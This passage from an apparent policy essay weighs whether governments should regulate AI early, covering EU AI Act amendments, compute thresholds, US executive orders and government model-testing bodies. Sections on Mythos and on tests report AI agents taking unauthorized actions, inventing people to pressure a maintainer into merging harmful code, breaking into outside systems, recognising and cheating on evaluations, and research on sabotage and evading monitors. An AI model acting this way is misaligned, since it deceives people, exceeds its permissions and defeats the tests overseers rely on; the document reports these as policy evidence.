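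Companies could not easily have complied by then. The Act relies on technical standards to explain what its general requirements mean in practice, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the requirements.

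The table lists the main changes and three features that stayed the same.

| Feature | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight areas | Requirements apply from August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Requirements apply from August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development, with no guaranteed level |
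| Machinery containing AI | Falls under the Act's own requirements | Moves to machinery law, with matching requirements due by August 2028 |
| Banned practices | Includes social scoring and manipulation | Adds AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| Supervision of systems built on a developer's own model | AI Office has powers alongside national authorities | AI Office alone, with some exceptions |
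| Risk categories | Banned, high-risk and lighter transparency duties | Same |
| The eight high-risk areas | Listed in an annex | Same |
| Threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Same |

Supervision changed substantially. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and fine companies that break the rules. Taking these tasks away from national authorities was probably easier because some of those authorities barely existed.

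The new dates will also affect which systems the Act covers. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly, and the Omnibus confirms that new copies of the same model share this exemption. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027, even if the tool never met the requirements. Under the old date, the tool would have had to meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on the market. The 1976 US chemicals law had a similar exemption for existing products.

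MathiasKB's exception does not explain most of these changes. The Omnibus gives late standards, late national authorities and the cost of compliance as its main reasons, and only the new ban responds directly to changes in AI and how people use it. The standards were supposed to make the Act flexible, since experts could revise them without changing the law, but they were late, and lawmakers had to amend the Act itself.

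The Commission wanted the requirements to start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as a final deadline. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between amending the law again and enforcing requirements that companies do not know how to meet.

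The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added last, has kept closer to its timetable. Its obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

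### What the Commission can change alone

The Commission can change some parts of the Act without a new law, through delegated acts. It sends the change to Parliament and the member states' governments, which have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. In McCubbins and colleagues' model, a reform fails unless everyone with a veto accepts it. With delegated acts, opponents need a majority to stop a change, so it can pass even if most lawmakers take no interest.

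The Commission can use this power to add or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas, revise the documents that companies must keep and change the threshold for systemic risk. Only legislation can add a ninth area, ban another practice or postpone the Act's requirements. The Omnibus gave the Commission three more such powers. It can now relax some requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU laws already give equivalent protection, write the matching AI requirements into machinery law, and update the codes that describe which AI systems an outside assessor may check. These powers last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

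Guidelines are easier still to change. In 2025 the Commission consulted on a draft that suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training used about 10²² operations (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure to 10²³. This tenfold increase could free a small developer from the whole chapter without a vote in Parliament. But the guidelines are not binding as the Act is, and a court could read the law differently.

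The threshold of 10²⁵ operations shows that power to change a rule may not be enough to get it changed. Pinsent Masons reads the Act as giving the Commission a legal duty to revise the figure when technological progress makes this necessary. By July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

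Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Omnibus then left the threshold unchanged, although the Commission had preferred to keep the question separate from its wider reforms. Changing it by delegated act would be legally simple, but the Commission would have to choose a new number and defend it to companies, governments and researchers who want different things.

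### When a measure stops tracking the danger

In an earlier article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Winter and Bullock explain why rules of this kind often go wrong. Lawmakers usually cannot enforce their real purpose directly, so they choose something easier to check. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, is a stand-in for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others drive dangerously at 50, but the limit is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. A rule becomes misspecified when its stand-in no longer serves the purpose well enough.

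A poorly defined rule can cover too much or too little. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars, which defined them so loosely that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature soon had to replace it. A 1967 treaty covered too little. It banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle.

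The closest precedent for AI thresholds is American export controls on supercomputers. The government restricted exports of machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to keep hostile countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the limit was 195. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the limit soon covered machines that foreign companies could sell freely. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. In 2000 it raised the limit three more times, ending at 85,000.

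By then the measure had failed. In the late 1990s engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into clusters that could outperform most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around any limit by ordering enough smaller machines. The government had raised the limit six times in less than ten years, but it took nearly seven years to replace the measure, which stayed in use until 2006.

American controls on AI chips are a more encouraging example. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to stay within the limits and sold those in China. A year later the department restricted the modified chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the rule took effect in less than a week. The department had broad authority over exports and a secretary, Gina Raimondo, who was determined to use it. But it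 was tightening a rule that companies were plainly working around, whereas the Commission has to decide whether its threshold is too low, too high or a poor measure altogether.

### Computing power and training costs

A fixed computing threshold for AI can become too broad and too narrow at once. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. If they cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The newer model would be just as dangerous but would fall far below the threshold.

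Such costs can fall quickly. Winter and Bullock report that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test dropped from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds that developers can improve small models by training them on the outputs of larger ones, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

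Raising the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold, as France and Germany wanted, would spare some smaller developers but miss more dangerous models that were trained efficiently. Lowering it would do the reverse. The Act reduces this problem by treating the threshold as a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, including after a warning from its scientific panel. Both decisions require staff who can judge what a model can do. A regulator with few experts would have to rely more on the threshold, even after it had stopped being useful.

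In its final form, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, would initially have applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. It would also have covered some expensive modifications of those models. The cost test would have kept startups and universities exempt if computing became cheap enough for them to pass 10²⁶ operations on a modest budget.

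But the same protection could have exempted dangerous models. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million when the law took effect, and the price halved every two years. After four years, the same training would cost $25 million, and a developer could use almost four times as much computing without coming under the law. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the computing threshold, but the dollar amount was in the statute and would have changed only with inflation, which would normally raise it while the price of computing fell. However far the agency lowered the computing threshold, the law would not have applied to a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train from scratch.

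Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it focused on the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The objection was reasonable, but a veto could not create a better test for which models to regulate. It also kept California from learning how often the bill's test would have failed and how quickly legislators would have corrected it.

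### The executive order that vanished

The United States has had less trouble getting rid of early AI rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order let the Commerce Department set new thresholds in case these became outdated. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports every quarter.

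President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The department never finalized the proposed regulation. None of the causes of rigidity in Pierson's theory had time to develop. Only a handful of companies had to report, no auditing industry had formed around the reports, and Congress had no vote on the revocation. CAISI, founded at about the same time as the order, outlasted it.

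This avoided lock-in, but the government also lost whatever it might have learned. Had quarterly reporting started at the beginning of 2025, officials would have received about seven rounds of reports by the autumn of 2026. They would have known which questions produced useful answers and how each company's models had changed each quarter. By October 2026, after incidents at Anthropic, the White House was again telling companies that reporting was compulsory, but it had no comparable system in place.

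A law passed by Congress would have been harder to repeal, but it might not have preserved much practice either. An administration that disliked the reports could have stopped reading them or assigned no one to follow up, and the reports might have been too brief to teach officials much. Still, once a reporting system is gone, staff can't improve it, and the next government has to start by persuading companies to build it again.

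### How sticky have the rules been?

The European amendments can support the view that early AI rules are easier to change than their critics feared. Within two years, lawmakers amended a flagship law to revise who enforces it and to ban a harm that had become much more common since the law's adoption. Similar corrections to the rules on radio licenses and toxic chemicals took decades.

That comparison is too generous, because most of what the EU changed had not yet started to apply. Companies had begun preparing for the high-risk requirements, but they had not spent years selling products that complied with them. Few businesses had reason to oppose postponement, since it gave all of them more time, although those that had prepared early lost some of their advantage. The duty to train staff is better evidence, because it had applied since February 2025 and lawmakers weakened it anyway. But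 the change made compliance easier, so companies put up little resistance.

The record so far fits a second interpretation better. Dates, duties and enforcement powers have changed, while the basic categories have stayed the same. The Act still divides AI by risk, lists the same eight areas and uses computing power to identify the most powerful models. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes the amendments as keeping the Act's core risk-based architecture. The supercomputer controls followed a similar pattern, as the threshold changed often but the metric was replaced only after a long delay.

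It is too soon to call this lock-in. Nobody has agreed on a better set of categories, and even critics of the 10²⁵ threshold disagree about what should replace it. The Commission has been under pressure over the threshold for only about a year and a half, a short time compared with the delays in the earlier cases. A harder test of whether the rules can change will come after December 2027, when companies, auditors and national authorities have built their routines around the high-risk requirements and some have reason to oppose changes.

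Postponement also means that national authorities will get almost no practice in enforcing the main high-risk requirements until more than three years after the Act entered into force. If the shortest forecasts are right, AI could become transformative before an inspector has finished the first case under those requirements. In this part of the Act, Europe would then have committed itself early to a set of categories without gaining much of the experience that was supposed to justify starting early.

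## Does practice gained early carry over to more powerful AI?

Europe's national authorities will lose little by starting late if what inspectors learn on one generation of AI is useless for the next. In the worked example, that alone could make waiting the better choice. Studies of inspectors in other fields give some idea of what officials learn on the job. Anthropic's announcement of an unusually dangerous model in April 2026 provided a first test with AI, because Britain's AISI and the American body then called CAISI had each been working for about two years or more.

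### What inspectors learn and forget

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 private audits of conditions at suppliers' factories. Audit teams with more experience or training reported more violations. But auditors reported fewer at factories they had visited before, perhaps because they had become less alert there or more sympathetic to the managers. An AI tester who examines every new model from the same company could develop the same problem.

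Experience can also make officials more lenient. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications through the US patent office. Experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and were more likely to grant the patent. They may have recognized good applications faster or stopped searching as hard.

*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern 2017) comes closest to the question about AI because it studies how a regulator handles a new kind of product. Even with decades of experience reviewing other devices, the US Food and Drug Administration took 34 percent (about seven months) longer to approve the first medical device of a given type than to approve later ones. The novelty of the technology made little difference to the delay. Approval became faster once the agency published objective guidelines, which suggests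 that the delay came less from the science than from the agency not knowing what evidence to ask for.

Organizations also forget skills they stop using. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard would have only about 3 percent of its knowledge left a year after stopping production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found slower losses at Lockheed, which kept about 61 percent of its experience building an airliner from one year to the next. When Lockheed began making a different version of the plane, only part of that experience carried over.

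Factories are easier to study than regulators because the hours of work spent on each ship or plane show how skilled the workforce is. A regulator keeps case files and written guidance, so it may lose skills more slowly than a factory does. But AI models have changed much more since 2023 than an airliner changes between versions.

### Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and let only selected technology and cybersecurity companies test it, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026). AISI also had access. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would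 take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI cautioned that the test could not show whether Mythos could attack a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. A newer version of the model, which AISI had received by May, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

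A body founded in April 2026 could not have produced these results in a week. It would have had no simulated networks, no secure place to run the model and probably no agreement with Anthropic, though it could have downloaded Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and hired private evaluators. AISI had begun pre-release testing by February 2024, three months after it opened, and published its first joint pre-release evaluation with its American counterpart that November. At a similar pace and with enough money, a new body might have run basic tests by summer 2026 and more demanding ones within a year.

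AISI's three-year record was less useful than its length suggests. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, says AISI could compare Mythos with earlier models because it had run the same tests since 2023. That is true of the easier puzzles, for which AISI has results on models going back to November 2022. For the harder ones, the comparison in AISI's report covers only models since August 2025. A body founded in the summer of 2025 could have made much of the same comparison if it had hired equally good people.

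It is harder to establish what CAISI did with Mythos. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That total doesn't show how it tested Mythos. The assessments it published that year covered, among others, three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3.

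According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), CAISI announced on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give it early access, as officials grew alarmed about Mythos's hacking ability. Mythos had been announced four weeks earlier. The Trump administration had promised such partnerships the previous July, so the alarm seems to have quickly secured agreements that nine months of ordinary policy had not. This weakens the argument that access takes years to negotiate, at least for the government of the country where the companies are based.

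Unlike AISI, the EU's AI Office had spent much of its first two years on guidelines and a code of practice for companies, and it had no access to Mythos in April. Its enforcement powers began that August, but in September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, only to selected US organizations. The EU's legal powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they give the AI Office little practice with models that companies don't offer there.

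### The June order and the green light

Mythos also changed American policy. In May, President Trump postponed signing an AI order hours before the ceremony. According to The Washington Times (2026), the draft proposed that the government screen AI products in advance, which it described as voluntary for companies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It kept a voluntary period of early access and ruled out any reading that would create a licensing system.

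*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order does not name CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of CAISI's parent institute, is only one of several officials the lead agencies must consult.

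Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much permanent review machinery it creates. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July the administration gave the model the "green light" for a broad launch.

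*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. It makes a good case about the effect on companies, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and waited 12 days for approval. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal, and this one had neither. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model and wants Congress to provide that power, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It objects mainly to one president controlling releases in secret.

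CAISI had little visible part in any of this. It is part of the Commerce Department, but a different bureau handles export controls. Its official page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its duties as unclassified evaluations and voluntary agreements, while the order's benchmark is classified. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* lists four leaders, including the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, none of whom comes from CAISI.

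The government had therefore built up a team of AI testers, but it gave the most important decision to the NSA because that agency has decades of experience breaking into computer networks and can handle classified methods. The NSA's older skills from another field may have carried over to Mythos better than CAISI's newer ones did. If so, that supports adding AI to the work of existing agencies, although experience in espionage would be less useful for judging whether a model can help someone make a biological virus or might evade its developer's control.

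### Lost staff and changed missions

CAISI also had trouble keeping experienced staff. In April, the same month as Mythos, it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Other staff also left. The center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

AP reports that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. NIST is still releasing the center's guidance. It is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Written guidance can preserve some knowledge after the people who wrote it leave, but a new employee following it would still have to learn how to notice that something is wrong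 with a test.

Changes of mission affect which skills stay in use. When the Biden-era institute became CAISI in 2025, the Commerce Department announced that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The center's job, according to NIST's page, is now to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assess foreign systems, and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Testing for hacking and weapons has continued through every change of name. Loss of control over AI is not among the examples listed, and a team that works on that risk less will become less skilled at handling it.

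AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025, but it continued its research on whether models might deceive or disobey people. In April 2026 it published work on whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July it published an account of its attempts to defeat the systems AI companies use to monitor their models. Outsiders can therefore learn more about an institute's priorities from its budget, job openings and recent projects than from a change of name.

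Some of the experience is building up outside government. In November OpenAI gave four private evaluators access to resources including unfinished models, source code and training data, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays in that case. One reason for government testing is that companies can limit private evaluators' access or end their contracts, but AISI's experience in September suggests that they can do much the same to a government.

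### Access that depended on goodwill

AISI worked closely with developers. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and changing its defenses in response to their findings. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had otherwise restricted it to selected US organizations.

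Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and it did not publicly explain why. Only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic refused again later that month, while the White House was temporarily blocking AISI's access.

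Good relations probably helped AISI regain access, but they gave it no power to require access. This kind of experience lasts only as long as the other side is willing to cooperate, whereas employees keep their skills after a dispute, at least for a while.

### Old habits and stronger models

Some of what a team learns on weak models could be dangerous with strong ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran hacking tests with internet access and without the developers' safeguards. Ticong reports 19 unauthorized actions by agents, spread over 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for all but two. In one case an agent tried to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project by making up people who urged a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm.

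A model that could barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise would have been much safer to test this way. AISI's experience helped staff respond to the incident but did not prevent it. They identified and published what the agents had done, and by 1 October had described changes to the security of their tests.

AISI was less successful at predicting progress. It spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The simulation had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in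 all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up mistake gave the models more access to the network than AISI intended. The models still had no passwords, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The mistake makes the models' success somewhat less impressive. It also makes the result rather worse for AISI, which had been running such tests for three years but misjudged both this one's difficulty and its starting point.

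### Tests that stop measuring

A regulator may practice for the wrong threat, as with the influenza plans that did not fit COVID-19. It may also watch for the right threat with tests that no longer detect it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this second problem. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that once people know how they will be judged, they work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen built cars that recognized an emissions test and polluted less during it. An AI model can learn to behave differently during a test without anyone telling it to.

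AISI has seen signs of this. In April 2026 an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. In July AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

A test can also fail because models become too good for it. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos then solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI gets a usable figure only by limiting how much text the models may process. It admits that the limit understates what they can do, but keeps it so that results remain comparable over time. A team can therefore find it hard to give up an old measure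 even when it knows the measure's faults.

Gasser and his co-authors say that all metrics decay under enough pressure, but their argument is stronger for tests of whether a model is honest or obedient than for tests of hacking. A model that breaks into a realistic network without cheating has shown that it can do so, whatever it knows about the test. Good behavior is much weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test. Practice with hacking tests is therefore more likely to remain useful, although tests of honesty and obedience would matter more if AI systems began to escape human control.

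When a test becomes too easy, evaluators usually write a harder one. AISI did this after warning in April that simulations without defenses would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Gasser and his co-authors want regulators to also ask why the old test failed and whether the assumptions behind it were wrong. They propose regular independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and a date when each test expires unless someone shows that it still works. They also cite a March 2026 report from CAISI's parent institute, which found that governments and companies know much less about monitoring AI after release than about testing it beforehand. Without better monitoring, an experienced tester cannot easily find out whether good test results lead to fewer accidents.

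### How many years are worth having

If skills fade, the value of starting early levels off. Suppose a testing body gains one unit of experience each year and loses 39 percent of what it already had, Benkard's figure for Lockheed. Its experience would never exceed about 2.6 units. It would reach 39 percent of that maximum after one year, 77 percent after three and 92 percent after five, and another five years would add only about 8 percentage points.

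Nobody has measured how fast AI testers lose their experience. The rate could be higher than Lockheed's because the tests go out of date along with the skills, or lower because staff learn general lessons about how tests fail. Unless the rate is very low, a body founded in 2023 has most of the practical advantage that one founded in 2013 would have had. To keep that advantage, it would have to continue testing the newest models. At Lockheed's rate, an institute that lost its staff or its access to models for two years would have about 37 percent of its experience left.

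This supports founding a testing body a few years before the government needs it, and paying to keep it active, but gives little reason to start decades ahead. Since governments don't know when transformative AI will arrive, they would have to maintain the body for as long as it might be needed. The Mythos episode offers much less evidence about the practice a full regulator needs. AISI and CAISI learned to test models, but neither had the power to order a company to withhold one. The US government learned something about using that power when it restricted Mythos, but it kept the framework it wrote afterwards secret, so regulators elsewhere could learn little from it.

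## Would a later regulator be better informed and free to choose?

The worked example assumed that by waiting, a government will learn which design works and still be free to adopt it. But the government might not learn much if companies don't share what they know about their models. Even if it does learn enough, the AI industry may by then be powerful enough to block the regulator the government wants.

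### What companies publish unprompted

Some knowledge will accumulate without a regulator. Companies advertise what their models can do, customers discover faults, and private groups keep records of accidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). But the database can include only incidents that somebody notices and reports. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the organizations they targeted never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. In those cases the public depended mainly on the developers to discover and disclose the break-ins.

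Researchers at Stanford and three other universities score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and companies. Still, after two years of rapid progress in AI, developers were little more open than before. They disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release, all of which a future regulator would especially need to know about. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so some companies could evidently have disclosed much more.

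Companies also go back on their promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The index gave no company a grade above C+.

Even a legal duty to disclose may achieve little until someone enforces it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Four of the five summaries they could find and assess, mostly from open-source developers, passed, so compliance was feasible. The AI Office started asking about missing summaries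 in August, once it could enforce the duty.

### Laws written after a crisis

A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may get it from a disaster, and would then have to design its regulator in a hurry. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that the United States makes most of its important financial laws this way, and makes them badly. Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, describes legislators who feel they must act before anyone understands what went wrong, and who adopt proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for a different problem.

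The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at several large companies, required auditors to check public companies' internal financial controls. Romano says Congress copied the provision from a 1991 banking law without analyzing whether it suited companies of every size. Compliance was expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, required regulators to write about 400 rules. Four years later, they had finished 52 percent and missed 45 percent of the law's deadlines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*.

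Romano would have such laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed them. By then people should understand the crisis better and be able to see what the law had done. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed laws that put their agencies through similar reviews. Romano reports that the reviews closed some minor agencies and improved others, but concedes that the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

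John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also thinks financial reform follows crashes, but he regards a crash as the only chance to pass it. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that investors are too scattered to organize, while banks lobby all the time. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome that lobbying, but once the anger fades, the banks gradually weaken the new rules.

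Coffee's best evidence is what happened to Dodd-Frank. The law was meant to limit pay schemes that reward bankers for taking risks, but by 2018 regulators had drafted elaborate rules and adopted none of them, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). Congress had also raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee accepts that hurried laws can go too far, and thinks $50 billion was probably too low. The EU moved more slowly after the crisis but had undone much less, which Coffee thinks is partly because no single party could take control of it.

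According to Romano, Coffee objects that banks would dominate the review of an expiring law, and that agencies usually fix a law's worst flaws anyway. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers are organized too, and that banks would find a public hearing in Congress harder to control than an agency's technical rulemaking. This is a reasonable answer about the review, but it doesn't address the vote that follows. Supporters of an expiring law must win both chambers and the president's signature to keep it, so the banks would need only one veto, in McCubbins and colleagues' terms, to let it lapse.

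Both scholars chose examples that suit their arguments. The audit requirement lasted for years although it burdened small companies, while the limits on pay threatened large banks and never took effect. A hurried AI law might similarly be hard to correct where it hurts small developers and easy to weaken where it restrains large ones.

Critics also question whether crises drive financial legislation. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major US laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that a close election, a bank merger and a pandemic also prompted major legislative efforts. It also finds that proposals rarely became law without substantial changes. Seven laws are a small sample, but Romano (2024) later examined 25 banking statutes and classed ten as crisis-driven. Ten out of 25 could still mean that crises make legislation more likely, depending on how much of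 the period was spent in crisis. If crises and their aftermath took up 25 years out of 100, ten laws in those years would be twice the rate of 15 laws in the other 75.

Laws written in calm periods can also turn out badly. No crisis forced international banking regulators to write the Basel II capital rules, which they began in 1998 and approved in 2004. Romano thinks the Basel rules helped cause the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks worldwide to hold the same kinds of assets, including mortgages. The regulators had expertise and six years to work, but they still misjudged a market that was changing during that time.

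### A race against the industry

In *Regulating AI*, a short chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) assumes that officials learn about AI's harms mainly by seeing people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But he argues that growth also gives the industry money, employees and public sympathy, which it can use to stop officials from acting on what they learn.

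Callander gives no equations or data, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the argument works. The last column assumes that the two chances are independent.

| Years of waiting | Chance of knowing the right rule | Chance of being able to pass it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| 9 | 95% | 10% | About 10% |

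The government does best by waiting three years. If a testing office helped it learn fast enough to have a 70 percent chance of knowing the right rule by then, its chance of success would rise from 30 to 42 percent.

Waiting for companies to volunteer the information may not work. Callander cites research with H. Li that found that a policymaker has difficulty getting AI developers to reveal what they know about harms, because the developers hope to profit from the technology, and that more competition makes this harder.

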